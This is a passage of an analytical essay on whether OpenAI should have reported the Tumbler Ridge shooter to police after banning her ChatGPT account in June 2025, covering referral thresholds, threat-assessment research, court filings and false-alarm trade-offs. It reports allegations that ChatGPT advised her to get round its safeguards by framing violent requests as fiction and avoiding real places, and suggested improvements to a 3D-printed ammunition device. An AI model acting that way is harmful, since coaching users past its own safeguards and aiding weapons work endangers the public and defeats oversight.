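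This is a good reason not to refer everyone who writes about violence, but a weaker reason to require imminence, because most of these people would fail the credibility requirement anyway. The student with a passing fantasy has no weapon, plan or settled intent. A company could drop the imminence requirement and still not report that student, if its reviewers judged credibility well.

In practice, the two requirements are partly linked. A date, a journey or a newly bought weapon makes an attack seem closer and the intent more believable. A reviewer who has to decide without such signs will make more mistakes about credibility. An imminence requirement does some good even if timing doesn't matter in itself, because it makes reviewers wait for better evidence.

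### What attackers reveal beforehand

Specialists call the disclosures in the second premise "leakage". *The Concept of Leakage in Threat Assessment* (Meloy and O'Toole, 2011) defines leakage as letting a third party know of "an intent to do harm to a target", and lists letters, diaries, blogs, emails and online videos among its forms. It also reports that leakage occurs in most cases of several kinds of attack, including school shootings.

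In 81% of the incidents in the Safe School Initiative, at least one other person knew in advance that the attacker was thinking about or planning the attack, and in 59% more than one person knew. Those who knew were nearly always friends, classmates or siblings. But only 17% of the attackers had threatened their targets directly. *Protecting America's Schools* (Secret Service National Threat Assessment Center, 2019), which covered 41 attacks between 2008 and 2017, also found that most of the attackers had communicated their intent.

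The rate is lower among adults. Silver and colleagues found leakage in 56% of the 63 shooters they studied, but in seven of the eight who were under 18. Eight is a very small sample, but the higher rate among minors is consistent with the school studies. Van Rootselaar was 17 when OpenAI reviewed her account.

How much attackers reveal is less clear than how often they reveal something. Some of the classmates in the Safe School Initiative knew exactly what the attacker intended, and a few knew the day. Others knew only that something "big" or "bad" was going to happen. *Bombing Alone* (Gill, Horgan and Deckert, 2014) examined 119 lone-actor terrorists. In 64% of the cases, family or friends knew of the person's intent to carry out an attack, and in 58% other people knew specific details of the research, planning or preparation. Many attackers therefore leave out the target, means and timing,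 but not all do, so a threshold that requires such details would catch only some of them.

It is unclear whether these rates apply to ChatGPT. The studies all predate it, and they mostly concern what attackers told people they knew. The closest item on Meloy and O'Toole's list is probably a diary, because the writer may not expect anyone to read it. People may be franker with a chatbot than with a classmate for that reason, which would make chat logs more useful than ordinary leakage. But they may instead use it to explore ideas they would never act on, which would make the logs less useful.

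The studies start with people who attacked and look back at what they had revealed, while a reviewer has to predict from a message whether its writer will attack. Leakage accompanied 81% of school attacks, but that figure doesn't show what share of people who leak go on to attack. Given how common violent talk is, that share must be far smaller. The high rate of leakage among attackers is a reason to look for it, but it doesn't justify referring everyone who produces it.

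OpenAI has relaxed its demand for details but still requires an imminent risk, so a reviewer would have to judge that an attack is close without being told when it is due. Threat assessors have some guidance for this. *The Role of Warning Behaviors in Threat Assessment* (Meloy, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2012) describes an "energy burst", in which activity related to the target becomes more frequent shortly before an attack, and "last resort" behaviour, in which someone comes to feel that violence is the only option left and must happen now. Both could appear in a chat log, but a reviewer would need to see enough of the user's history to notice the change.

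### Intervening early

The third premise, that the early period is the easiest time to intervene, is plausible. While an attack is still some way off, a family can lock up its guns, a school can talk to the student and a doctor can offer treatment. None of these steps requires an arrest, and if the worry proves groundless, they do less harm than sending armed police to someone's home.

The closest evidence comes from averted attacks. *Averting Targeted School Violence* (National Threat Assessment Center, 2021) analysed 67 plots against American schools between 2006 and 2018, involving 100 current or former students. In every case somebody noticed the plot and reported it, most often another student who had seen or heard the plotter talk about it.

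The study shows that people can discover plots and stop them before the attack begins, but it doesn't establish that intervening early works better than intervening late. The researchers did not compare the two, and nobody can know how many of the 100 would have gone through with it. The plots that were discovered may also have been the careless or half-hearted ones.

Defenders of imminence answer that the requirement limits intrusion. Predictions of violence are more reliable for tonight than for next spring, because people calm down, lose interest or get help in the meantime. Police who visit someone months before a possible attack will often be visiting a person who would never have carried it out. An imminence rule also gives users some idea of when the company might report a private conversation. A rule based on credibility alone leaves more to the company's discretion.

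This is a serious argument for keeping the threshold high, but professional practice is less strict about timing. In O'Toole's guide, high-level threats were those that seemed to pose an imminent danger. She also advised schools to contact the police in most medium-level cases, partly to find out more and decide whether the threat was really high or low. But under OpenAI's threshold, staff have to conclude that the risk is imminent and credible before they ask anyone who might know.

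The last reply is that the guide was written for schools, and a school assessing a threat usually knows the student. Its staff can interview the student, speak to the parents and check again in a month. Professionals who manage people for long periods before there is any known date for violence rely on such contact. OpenAI has an account, some text and perhaps a name, and the experts who advise it can't interview the user's parents either. In its October 2026 post, which Rijo quotes, the company said that the police, families and mental health professionals "bring critical authority, context and real-world reach".

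OpenAI's lack of context is a reason for it to distrust its own judgement about slow-building cases, but also a reason to pass them to the police or a school. They may know more about the user, but they can't connect that knowledge with a chat log they have never seen. One of the referrals OpenAI has publicised since it relaxed its criteria suggests that the company can act on a slow-building case. According to a news report that Rijo describes, a Brazilian farmer was accused of discussing, over two months, plans to kill his son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's justice ministry. The farmer's lawyer denies his guilt, so we can't tell from this case whether an attack was coming.

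Much of the difficulty comes from having no option between staying silent and contacting the police. OpenAI's other measures mostly restrict the user. Constantin reported in October 2026 that ChatGPT will be able to end a conversation when someone seems fixated on violence, and that OpenAI may pause the account if this keeps happening. Neither step puts the user in touch with anyone who could assess them. Parental alerts can do a little more, but only for teenagers with linked accounts. If a company could send credible but undated cases to a threat-assessment team that included psychologists as well as officers, early referral would be less intrusive and the argument for waiting would be much weaker.

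Even without such a team, the evidence favours Cory's treatment of imminence over a fixed requirement. OpenAI should refer the gun owner with a detailed plan for a real workplace even though he hasn't picked a day, but not the man who wished his colleagues dead, unless something more turns up. The drawback is that the decision then depends almost entirely on credibility, which is hard to judge from a chat log.

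## How the threshold was applied to the account in June 2025

OpenAI has confirmed only that Van Rootselaar's first account was flagged, that human reviewers examined it, and that the company decided to ban her without referring her to police. Most other details come from unnamed sources or from people who are suing the company.

### From the flag to the ban

In June 2025, Van Rootselaar described violent scenarios to ChatGPT. The Wall Street Journal's sources said that the scenarios involved guns and that Van Rootselaar described them over several days. OpenAI has said that it flagged the account for discussing violence against other people (O'Brien and Khan, 2026, *OpenAI Back in Court Over Canada School Shooter's Use of ChatGPT*).

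Bond reported that a lawsuit filed in April 2026 on behalf of Maya Gebala, a 12-year-old who survived the attack with severe injuries, alleges that the system flagged the account for "gun violence activity and planning". The phrase sounds like a category that software uses to sort conversations. If so, it could cover loose talk about shootings as well as real plans, and it would not contradict O'Leary's statement that OpenAI found no credible and imminent planning.

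About a dozen employees then discussed the account. The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which summarises the newspaper's report, adds that those who wanted to call the police took their case to senior management, which turned them down.

The plaintiffs describe more agreement among staff. Edelson PC (2026), their law firm, says the April complaints allege that a specialised safety team found a credible and specific threat to real people and urged the company's leaders to notify the RCMP. EconoTimes' *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen’s Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) describes another complaint, which Mark Stacey, Shannda Aviugana-Durand's husband, filed in amended form on 8 December 2026. Stacey alleges that the Intelligence and Investigations team recommended a referral and that OpenAI rejected the recommendation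 twice.

In the newspaper's version, only some of the dozen wanted to call the police, so the others presumably disagreed or were undecided. Both versions could be true if the investigators agreed among themselves and the doubters worked in other departments. If the proposal was rejected twice, someone must have raised it again after the first refusal. That suggests a serious disagreement, though the second attempt may have added no new evidence.

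The newspaper and the plaintiffs may not be independent sources. O'Brien and Khan quote the plaintiffs' allegation that employees leaked the story because they "could no longer stomach the company's silence". If that is true, the newspaper's sources probably included people who had lost the argument and had reason to present the evidence as strong. The plaintiffs may have learned some of what they allege from the same people or from the newspaper itself.

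O'Leary's letter does not mention any disagreement. She wrote that "we" did not identify credible and imminent planning, based on what "we could see at that time". "We" could mean the reviewers or the company as a whole. If investigators saw a credible threat and someone senior disagreed, the sentence could still accurately describe the company's final view, but the Canadian ministers who received the letter could not have learned of the disagreement from it.

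### What reviewers could have seen

In April 2026 the American magazine Mother Jones (2026) noted that none of the June chat logs were public. That September its journalist Mark Follman published what the magazine said were excerpts from Van Rootselaar's conversations. In the article, which The Canadian Press' *‘Horrifying’: Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats* (2026) summarises, Follman reported that OpenAI had closed one of her accounts because she had asked ChatGPT for advice on scenarios for a mass killing at a real and well-known shopping mall. This must have been her first account, because OpenAI did not discover the second until after the shooting.

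If the report is right, reviewers were looking at conversations that involved a real place and requests for advice. People also ask for advice when they are writing a thriller or designing a game, and the word "scenarios" is consistent with either purpose. The Decoder reports that Van Rootselaar's simulated shooting on Roblox also took place in a shopping mall. OpenAI's reviewers probably didn't know about the simulation. If they had, they could have concluded either that the chats were research for a game or that the game was a rehearsal for a real shooting.

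Much of the most disturbing material seems to date from after the ban. According to Follman, ChatGPT advised Van Rootselaar on her second account to get around its safeguards by presenting violent requests as fictional or hypothetical and by leaving out real places. *How ChatGPT Advised the Tumbler Ridge Shooter* (Follman, 2026), which the Canadian news site The Tyee ran on 3 November, quotes ChatGPT telling her, "You can still be twisted." A second Mother Jones article, also from November, was about an ammunition device she had 3D-printed. ChatGPT called the device "super cute" and later suggested improvements, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026).

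On 3 December 2026, Jacqueline Scott Corley, the judge in the California lawsuits, rejected OpenAI's request to keep the chat logs sealed, allowing only narrow redactions, mainly of advice on weapons and explosives. New filings that quote the chats followed within days, as *How ChatGPT helped Canadian school shooter plan an attack and avoid detection* (McQue, 2026) reported. *ChatGPT allegedly wrote violent stories for Tumbler Ridge shooter* (Global News, 2026) covers a 90-page complaint that includes the allegation about the stories.

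In a short online note, the commentator Jack Hopkins (2026) reports that the plaintiffs in the new filings allege that Van Rootselaar and ChatGPT exchanged nearly 29,000 messages over more than a year. If the exchanges continued until the attack, as Stacey alleges, they began several months before the ban. Reviewers in June 2025 could therefore have seen only some of the messages, and the total doesn't show how many.

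OpenAI responded to the suits with a motion to dismiss, and a less redacted version became public on 7 December. In it, OpenAI accused the plaintiffs of quoting the conversations selectively, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). The company said ChatGPT had refused more than 1,800 of Van Rootselaar's prompts and recommended professional help more than 500 times. According to EconoTimes, it also said in the motion that over 10,000 of the messages did not mention her old school or any of the people suing.

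If the 29,000 messages include those in both directions, ChatGPT sent roughly 14,500 of them and refused about one prompt in eight. That refusal rate could reflect strict safeguards or an unusually persistent user, depending on how many of the other prompts were harmless. The fact that so many messages didn't mention the school may help OpenAI in court, but it matters less to the decision in June. A credible plan to attack a mall would have been a reason for a referral even if Van Rootselaar had never mentioned her old school.

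The Mother Jones excerpts call for some caution because Follman relied on unnamed sources and the magazine's parent organisation was suing OpenAI over copyright, as the magazine disclosed in April. But one reason Corley gave for not sealing the logs was that media coverage had already made many of the conversations public, which suggests that at least some of the published excerpts are genuine. OpenAI's complaint about selective quotation is also not a claim that the quotations were invented.

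The table separates what reviewers could have seen from what they could not.

| Information | Where or when it appeared | Could reviewers have seen it in June 2025? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discussion of violence against other people | First account | Yes | Confirmed by OpenAI |
| Several days of gun-violence scenarios | First account | Yes | Reported by the Wall Street Journal |
| A famous real mall as the target | First account | Yes | Reported by Mother Jones |
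| Van Rootselaar describing herself as a minor with mental health problems | Account unclear | Possibly | Described in Corley's ruling |
| The 3D-printed ammunition device | Account unclear | Possibly | Reported by Mother Jones |
| The simulated mall shooting | Roblox | Not on ChatGPT | Reported by the Wall Street Journal |
| Advice on getting around safeguards | Second account | No | Reported by Mother Jones and alleged in court |
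| A conversation titled "School Shooting Timing" | 10 February 2026 | No | Alleged in court |

### Serious, credible, imminent

Serious physical harm is the easiest part of the threshold to assess. Every account of the June conversations involves shootings, and an attack of the kind described would have killed people. The only doubt is whether the people in danger were real, which depends on whether the risk was credible.

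Credibility requires evidence of intent and ability. The known facts about intent favour taking the conversations seriously. Van Rootselaar returned to the subject over several days, reportedly chose a real place and asked for advice, and some of the people who read the full exchange were worried enough to want the police involved. But she does not say in any of the published material from June that she meant to attack anyone. The logs would show whether she wrote as herself or through a character, whether she had a grievance, and how she responded when ChatGPT tried to steer her away.

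There is less evidence about her ability to carry out an attack. A town of 2,700 people is unlikely to have a famous mall, so the supposed target was probably far from home for a 17-year-old. She would also have needed a gun. Mother Jones reports that the police had confiscated guns from the family home and later returned them, but OpenAI could have known this only if she had mentioned it. Her age and mental health, if she disclosed them on the first account, might have made reviewers either more worried about her or more reluctant to send police to a distressed teenager's home.

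On O'Toole's scale for grading school threats, a real location and a method would probably put the case at the medium level or higher, where she usually advised contacting the police. OpenAI later said it would now refer the same account, which also suggests that the conversations were worrying enough to be credible, since it would make little sense to refer someone whose chats looked like ordinary fiction. If Follman's report about the mall is accurate, the threat was probably credible in the sense that it deserved to be taken seriously, even though the chance of an attack may have been low.

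OpenAI's decision is easiest to defend on imminence. None of the published material from June gives a date for an attack. More than seven months passed before Van Rootselaar attacked, and she chose a different place. But the delay doesn't prove that no attack was close in June. She might have been about to act and then changed her mind, perhaps because of the ban.

The employees who reportedly saw an imminent risk may have had evidence that is still unpublished. They may also have been reacting to the pace of the conversations, since several days of intense interest can be a warning sign when they mark a change in someone's behaviour. Reviewers would have had to compare those days with her earlier messages to identify such a change. OpenAI says its reviewers look at patterns over time, but it has not said how far back they looked in this case.

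O'Leary's reason for relaxing the criteria was that users might not discuss an attack's target, means and timing. If Van Rootselaar had named a mall and was talking about guns, she had already given a target and a means, so the missing date would be the most likely reason for the refusal. This inference is uncertain, because O'Leary was describing a general change and reviewers may have seen the mall as the setting of a story rather than as a target.

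On the published evidence, the refusal was defensible under a strict reading of "imminent", but it is harder to defend under Justice Cory's approach in *Smith v. Jones*, where a detailed and serious threat could count as imminent even if it gave no date. Either judgement could change when more of the June conversations become public.

### Who refused

OpenAI has not publicly named the person who made the final decision. The September 2026 complaints blame Lehane, a veteran political strategist, and his global affairs team. Deidre Rushlow, a teacher at the school, alleges in her complaint that the decision not to call the police was made by "Lehane himself, or by someone in his chain of command", and that Altman ratified it.

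Jay Edelson, the plaintiffs' lead lawyer, told Bond that Lehane was focused on the political and public relations consequences if the matter became public. But Rushlow's allegation is not first-hand, and the plaintiffs have not named Lehane as a defendant.

Kwon has called the claim of Lehane's involvement "absolutely false" and denied that politics or public relations played any part. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI said in its December motion that Altman was not involved either, and denied acting to protect its valuation, its public image or a planned stock market listing.

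Kwon's statement addresses Lehane's own involvement, but the complaint also allows that someone below Lehane was involved. Kwon's denial of any public relations motive would cover that person too, but Kwon has an interest in the matter because the investigators and lawyers report to him, and a bad decision by either group would reflect on his part of the company. The plaintiffs also have an interest in portraying executives as putting the company's image before children's lives.

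OpenAI could have decided against a referral without such a motive. A threat-assessment leader in American law enforcement told Mother Jones that organisations often document a worrying case and then "talk themselves out of it" because they fear making a wrongful report. A Canadian law enforcement source was harsher, and thought the ban looked like an attempt to limit "corporate risk". Both were judging from outside the company. Someone with direct knowledge of OpenAI's safety operations told the magazine that its safety leaders take preventing harm very seriously. The same person said that the criteria for a referral can vary with each country's rules, though there is no evidence that this affected Van Rootselaar's case.

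What went wrong depends on who made the decision. If lawyers or investigators refused because they saw no sign of an imminent attack, the wording of the threshold probably determined the outcome. If a communications executive refused to avoid bad publicity, the threshold was only the official reason, and a better threshold might have made no difference. The company's internal messages from June could settle this. The plaintiffs can demand them if the suits survive OpenAI's motion to dismiss, which the court is due to hear on 11 February 2027.

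### The second account

OpenAI found Van Rootselaar's second account only after her name became public and then, according to O'Leary, gave it to the police. OpenAI began contacting the RCMP two days after the attack, according to a CBC report that Mother Jones cites.

O'Leary did not explain how the company found the second account. If someone searched for Van Rootselaar's name, it is odd that her name had not already linked the account to the first one, unless she used her real name on only one of them. Investigators may instead have worked from other clues, such as a shared device.

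According to Edelson PC, the complaints allege that Van Rootselaar continued the same conversations on the second account and that OpenAI again did nothing. The word "again" suggests that the company knew what was happening. OpenAI says it did not know of the account until after the shooting, which would mean it never made a second decision not to refer Van Rootselaar to police.

The plaintiffs argue that OpenAI removed a dangerous user from one account, told no one what it had seen, and left her free to return. A threat assessment professional with decades of experience told Mother Jones that "subjects work around an account ban and keep going", and described a recent attacker who had evaded a ban and used a chatbot to write threatening material for his victims.

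The ban may have made her harder to detect. Follman reports that OpenAI closed her first account over scenarios involving a real mall, and that ChatGPT later advised her to avoid real places. If both reports are accurate, she learned to leave out the kind of detail that had led to the ban. The second account would then have looked more like fiction to a reviewer, and its credibility would have been harder to judge. A reviewer who knew about the first account would have had good reason to doubt that it was fiction.

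OpenAI argues that its safeguards drove her away from ChatGPT, disputing the plaintiffs' claim that updates in autumn 2025 made it easier for her to obtain violent material. The company cites a message she wrote after ChatGPT had steered a run of answers towards safety, in which she complained about the new version and said she would use other AI tools instead. IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026), a Chinese report on the motion, reports that by OpenAI's count her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90%.

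That would weaken the claim that ChatGPT was steadily encouraging her up to the attack. It is much weaker evidence that she had become less dangerous, because she may have taken the same interests to another company's chatbot, where OpenAI could not see them. Stacey's complaint also alleges that ChatGPT sent her its last message on the day of the shooting, in the conversation titled "School Shooting Timing". If that is right, she had not stopped using ChatGPT altogether.

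OpenAI's count of 1,800 refusals covers both of Van Rootselaar's accounts, without a split between them. If many of the refusals came on the second account, ChatGPT was repeatedly declining violent or otherwise unsafe requests from someone the company says it had not noticed. ChatGPT can refuse a request without flagging it to a person. But even if OpenAI did not recognise Van Rootselaar, conversations on the second account could have triggered a flag of their own, as those on the first had in June. O'Leary does not address in the letter whether they did. If they did, a reviewer may have looked at the account and dismissed it without knowing that the company had already banned the same user for violence.

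## Whether a report in June 2025 could have prevented the shooting

A referral in June 2025 could have prevented the shooting only if the police had acted on it and their action had removed either Van Rootselaar's access to guns or her wish to use them. The effect would also have had to last until February, nearly eight months later.

All three steps had to succeed, so the chance of preventing the attack was lower than the chance of any one of them. As a made-up example, if each step had an 80% chance of following from the one before, the overall chance would be about 51%. At 50% each, it would be 12.5%. This is why it is easier to argue that a phone call *could* have prevented the killings, as British Columbia does, than that it *would* have, which is closer to what a plaintiff has to prove in a negligence case.

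### What the authorities already knew

The RCMP knew about Van Rootselaar before OpenAI did. Officers had apprehended her more than once under British Columbia's Mental Health Act, and some of the apprehensions led to hospital stays, CKOM reported, citing Deputy Commissioner Dwayne McDonald. The Act lets police take someone to a doctor if the person appears to have a mental disorder and is acting in a way likely to endanger themselves or others. The Globe and Mail reported that she spent weeks in treatment in Prince George in 2023. A family friend said Van Rootselaar had once tried to burn the house down by setting fire to a mattress.

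The police last visited the home in spring 2025 over her mental health, including self-harm. That was at most a few months before OpenAI banned her account. She had dropped out of school about four years before the attack, so she had no teachers or counsellors watching over her.

The police have released only an outline of these contacts. It does not indicate that anyone had told them before June 2025 that she was thinking about killing strangers.

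### The seized guns

The police had also taken guns from the family home and later returned them. Accounts conflict over when this happened and whether Van Rootselaar used any of those guns in the attack.

The day after the shooting, the RCMP said that officers had seized the guns "a couple of years ago" and returned them "at a later point in time" after a successful court petition (Global News, 2026). That puts the seizure in about 2024. CBC News later said the guns were seized over mental health concerns. The police statement didn't give a date for the return, but a relative told The Globe and Mail that the guns came back roughly a month before the shooting, which would mean January 2026.

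On 13 February, McDonald said police had never seized the main gun used at the school or the shotgun used at the house, and did not know where the main gun had come from. Reports differ on what kind of gun it was. The radio station 620 CKRM reported that McDonald had called it a shotgun, while the local news site paNOW listed the two guns found at the school as a long gun and a modified rifle. Police had at first described the modified rifle as a modified handgun, according to Medicine Hat News (2026).

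The American criminal complaint against Bryant, however, includes messages in which Van Rootselaar allegedly says she will use an SKS semi-automatic rifle that the police had confiscated and then returned, according to CP24's *FBI documents on Tumbler Ridge murders reveal gaps in Canadian gun control* (2026). The headline of Global News' *Court filing claims RCMP allegedly returned gun later used in Tumbler Ridge* (2026), from November, goes further and says the shooter used the returned gun.

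Both accounts could be true if the SKS was the second gun at the school. If it was the main gun, either McDonald or the court filing is wrong. McDonald spoke three days into the investigation, after the police had corrected their description of one gun. The modifications may also have made the rifle hard to trace. The messages show what Van Rootselaar meant to use, which may differ from what she fired.

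The RCMP may already know the answer. In September its commissioner, Mike Duheme, wrote that information about the guns would stay secret during the investigation (Bronskill, 2026, *RCMP boss Duheme says it's still too soon to release details*). The next month, the RCMP (2026) said that withholding details did not mean it had failed to determine some of the answers, and that it was protecting possible prosecutions in both countries. That is a good reason for secrecy, though disclosure would also embarrass the force if it had handed back a murder weapon.

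### What the Bryant complaint adds

The complaint, which an FBI agent swore in October 2026, quotes many of the messages that Bryant and Van Rootselaar exchanged on Discord, an online chat service. The complaint's contents are allegations, and Bryant has pleaded not guilty.

*‘I shot them’* (Holliday, 2026) reports that in August 2025 Van Rootselaar told Bryant she wanted to carry out the deadliest mass shooting in Canadian history. She wrote that she did not want to attack a school, although she saw reasons to choose one, and would prefer a mall. According to the complaint, the discussion of preparations came later, between November 2025 and the day of the attack. On 6 January 2026 Van Rootselaar asked whether Bryant would report her if she attacked her old high school instead of a mall. Bryant allegedly promised not to.

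Bryant sometimes tried to talk her out of the plan and objected to a school as the target, according to The Northern Light's *Belligham resident arrested in connection to February B.C. school shooting*. But prosecutors say Bryant also sent money, gave practical advice and suggested deleting messages. Bryant never went to the police, and Discord reported the conversation only after the shooting.

| Date | Event | Basis |
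|---|---|---|
| About 2024 | Police seize guns from the home | RCMP, approximate date |
| Spring 2025 | Last police visit, over mental health and self-harm | Press reports |
| June 2025 | OpenAI bans the first account and makes no referral | Confirmed by OpenAI |
| August 2025 | Van Rootselaar tells Bryant she wants to commit a mass shooting, preferably at a mall | Alleged in the complaint |
| November 2025 | The two begin discussing preparations | Alleged in the complaint |
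| January 2026 | The seized guns come back | A relative's account |
| 6 January 2026 | Van Rootselaar raises her old school as a target | Alleged in the complaint |
| 10 February 2026 | The attack | Confirmed by police |

If these dates are right, OpenAI was probably correct in June 2025 that no attack was imminent in the everyday sense. Van Rootselaar was still comparing kinds of target two months later, and the preparations that prosecutors describe were about five months away. The complaint doesn't rule out an earlier plan, because it covers only what she told one person, but nothing in it suggests that she was about to attack in June.

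The same dates make the June conversations look less like a passing fantasy. If Mother Jones is right that those conversations concerned a real mall, Van Rootselaar held on to the idea of attacking a mall for at least two months, and apparently until January. OpenAI's reviewers could not have known she would hold on to it, but in hindsight she resembles the gun owner with a credible plan and no date, whom a strict imminence test excludes. June may also have been a good time to intervene, because she had not started preparing and the police may still have had some of the family's guns.

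### Whether the police would have acted

The police would first have had to work out who she was. OpenAI considered alerting the RCMP, so it must have believed the user was in Canada, but it is unclear whether the first account was in her real name. If it wasn't, officers would have had to trace her from other account details.

Once the police had a name, they would probably have acted, at least by visiting the house. Tumbler Ridge is a small town, and local officers had recently been to the home. They had already taken the shooter for assessment and removed guns. The Mental Health Act also lets officers rely on information from other people, so they could have taken the chats into account. A criminal charge was less likely if she had written about scenarios without saying she would carry them out.

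A police visit might have achieved little. In May 2023 the FBI passed tips about online threats of a school shooting to a sheriff's office in the US state of Georgia. Deputies interviewed a 13-year-old boy, who denied making the threats, and his father, who said the boy did not have unsupervised access to the family's hunting guns. The deputies found no grounds for an arrest. In September 2024 police arrested the same boy over a shooting that killed four people at Apalachee High School.

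### Whether police action would have removed the guns or the intent

A referral could have mattered most when a court or the police were deciding whether to return the guns. According to Law360 Canada's *Section 117.05 firearms hearing*, a Canadian judge hearing an application to keep seized guns looks at all the evidence and asks whether there are legitimate concerns on a balance of probabilities, meaning more likely than not.

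In *Dupree*, the case it discusses, the police seized a woman's guns after a call from her doctor. She had had some suicidal thoughts and had stopped taking her medication because of side effects. But she was in therapy and had no criminal record, and her husband testified that he did not think she was a danger to herself or the family. The court refused to let the state keep the guns.

*Dupree* shows that a history of mental illness may not be enough to keep guns from their owner, even when a doctor has raised concerns. Evidence that someone in the house had spent days describing shootings to a chatbot would have been different because it pointed to a danger to other people, and it could have changed the result in a close case.

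This argument has two difficulties. Whoever handled the petition would have had to know about the referral, and the chats would have concerned Van Rootselaar, not the guns' lawful owner, whom a judge might have considered a responsible gun owner. Elenore Sturko, a former RCMP officer who sits in the provincial legislature, told CJDC-TV that owners have a legal right to apply for the return of their guns, and asked what arguments had led to the return in this case. Lawyers who spoke to CTV News asked why the guns had gone back to a home where police had previously apprehended the teenager under the Mental Health Act. A referral might not have prevented the return either, since the authorities already had one reason to keep the guns away from her and returned them anyway.

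Keeping the SKS out of the house might not have disarmed her either. According to McDonald, police had never held the shotgun used at the house or the main gun used at the school. After the attack, police removed two guns from the home, along with "a number of other firearms", according to paNOW. Winnipeg Free Press' *FBI depicts Tumbler Ridge shooter's guns, including 'SKS' once confiscated by RCMP* (2026) reports that Bryant told officers Van Rootselaar had stolen guns and ammunition from the family safe and hidden them in her room. To disarm her, officers would have had to remove every gun she could reach. Removing only some of them might still have saved lives, if she had attacked with a less deadly weapon.

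It is harder to judge whether police action would have changed her intent. The complaint describes her as increasingly angry and suicidal after an earlier stay in hospital, so another stay could have made matters worse. But prosecutors say that the day before the attack she told Bryant she did not want to go ahead unless she knew for certain that someone would livestream it. If she was still setting conditions in February, a serious conversation with the police or a doctor eight months earlier might have turned her away from violence, or it might have taught her to hide her plans better.

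### Whether the effect would have lasted

A hospital stay that began in June would probably have ended well before February. British Columbia sets no limit on the total length of involuntary treatment, CKOM reports, but the hospital has to keep renewing the certificate that authorises it. Van Rootselaar had been released after each of her earlier stays.

A court order about guns could have lasted longer. After a hearing, a judge can order seized guns forfeited and ban a person from having weapons for up to five years, according to Wyman & Williamson, an Alberta law firm. A ban on Van Rootselaar alone would have had little direct effect, because her minor's firearms licence had expired in 2024 and she took the guns from someone else's safe. It could have helped indirectly, because Canada's Criminal Code lets a judge restrict the gun access of someone who lives with a banned person. Forfeiting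 the household's guns would have been more effective.

Otherwise, the effect would have depended on someone keeping the case open. An officer or a mental health team might have checked on her through the autumn, when she was allegedly discussing preparations with Bryant. But she turned 18 in August 2025, and an adult who was not in school and faced no criminal charge could easily have ended up with no one responsible for following her case.

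### A decisive fact or one more warning

On the more hopeful view, the authorities would have learned from a referral that Van Rootselaar was imagining mass shootings, which they apparently did not know. With that information, a doctor could have assessed her as a danger to others, and a court could have refused to return the guns.

The less hopeful view is that a report from OpenAI would have been one more warning to a system that had already received several and still allowed the guns to be returned. This is awkward for British Columbia, because its claim against OpenAI assumes that its own hospitals and prosecutors, among others, would have responded well.

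This dispute depends largely on when the guns were returned. If the relative is right that it was January 2026, a referral would have been on file for about half a year by then, and the view that it could have prevented the shooting is more convincing. If the guns were returned before June 2025, there was no pending return to block, so a referral would have had to prompt a second seizure on new grounds, which the earlier record gives less reason to expect. The police warrant applications released in August 2026 might have helped establish the date, but CFJC Today's *Court documents reveal confusion around number of shooters in Tumbler Ridge killings* (2026) describes them as heavily redacted.

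On the published evidence, a referral would probably have brought the police to the house and had a real chance of preventing the attack, but no one can be certain that it would have. That uncertainty is only a weak defence of OpenAI's decision, because in June 2025 the company could not have known whether the RCMP would mishandle a referral, and the police could not assess conversations they had never seen.

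## False alarms and privacy when more users are reported

If OpenAI's threshold had been low enough to refer Van Rootselaar to police in June 2025, the company would also have referred other people who wrote similar things and never hurt anyone. Very few ChatGPT users will ever try to kill someone, so even with an accurate process, OpenAI can refer many more harmless people than dangerous ones.

### A worked example

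All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that ChatGPT has 1 billion users and that 100 of them will carry out a serious attack in the coming year. Automated systems flag 90 of the 100, along with about 100,000 other people. The software would be impressively accurate, wrongly flagging only one harmless user in 10,000. Even so, fewer than one in 1,000 of the people it flagged would be an attacker.

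Human reviewers then decide whom to refer. Under strict review, they refer 80% of the flagged attackers and 0.5% of the other flagged users. Under looser review, they refer 95% of the attackers and 5% of the others.

| | Strict review | Looser review | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers referred | 72 | about 86 | about 14 more |
| False alarms | 500 | 5,000 | 4,500 more |
| Attackers flagged but not referred | 18 | about 4 | about 14 fewer |
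| Attackers never flagged | 10 | 10 | none |
| Share of referrals that involve an attacker | about 13% | about 1.7% | |

The looser rule produces more than 300 false alarms for each extra attacker it catches, because strict review already picks out the clearest cases. It adds referrals for 15% of flagged attackers and 4.5% of flagged harmless users, so an attacker is only about three times as likely as a harmless user to be added. That difference is too small to offset the more than 1,000 harmless users flagged for every attacker.

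The number of false alarms depends heavily on the 5% rate. If reviewers referred 95% of the attackers but only 1% of the others, referring the extra 14 attackers would add 500 false alarms instead of 4,500. Outsiders can't tell which rate is closer to OpenAI's. In *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, a study of how chatbot conversations become exposed, Christakis (2026) writes that companies' referral criteria, volumes and error rates are "almost entirely outside public view". OpenAI has not disclosed how many of its more than 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026 were false alarms.

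OpenAI may not know that number either. If the police visit someone who then does nothing, the person may have been harmless all along, or the visit may have stopped an attack.

### What the example leaves out

The example sorts everyone into attackers and harmless people, but real risk varies by degree. The 5,000 false alarms could include a novelist with no violent intentions and an armed man with a grudge who had a one-in-twenty chance of attacking someone. If the man would not have attacked, both count as false alarms, though most people would want someone to check on him.

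It also counts missed attackers and needless police visits without comparing the harm each does. If a referral prevents an attack one time in four, which is again an invented number, the 14 extra referrals of attackers would prevent three or four attacks, with roughly 1,300 false alarms for each attack prevented. If a false alarm means an awkward conversation on the doorstep, many people would accept that many to save one life. But if each attack would have killed one person, and one needless visit in 1,300 ended in a death, the looser rule would save nobody overall. The case for it is stronger if the attacks it prevents would have killed several people each, as the one in Tumbler Ridge did.

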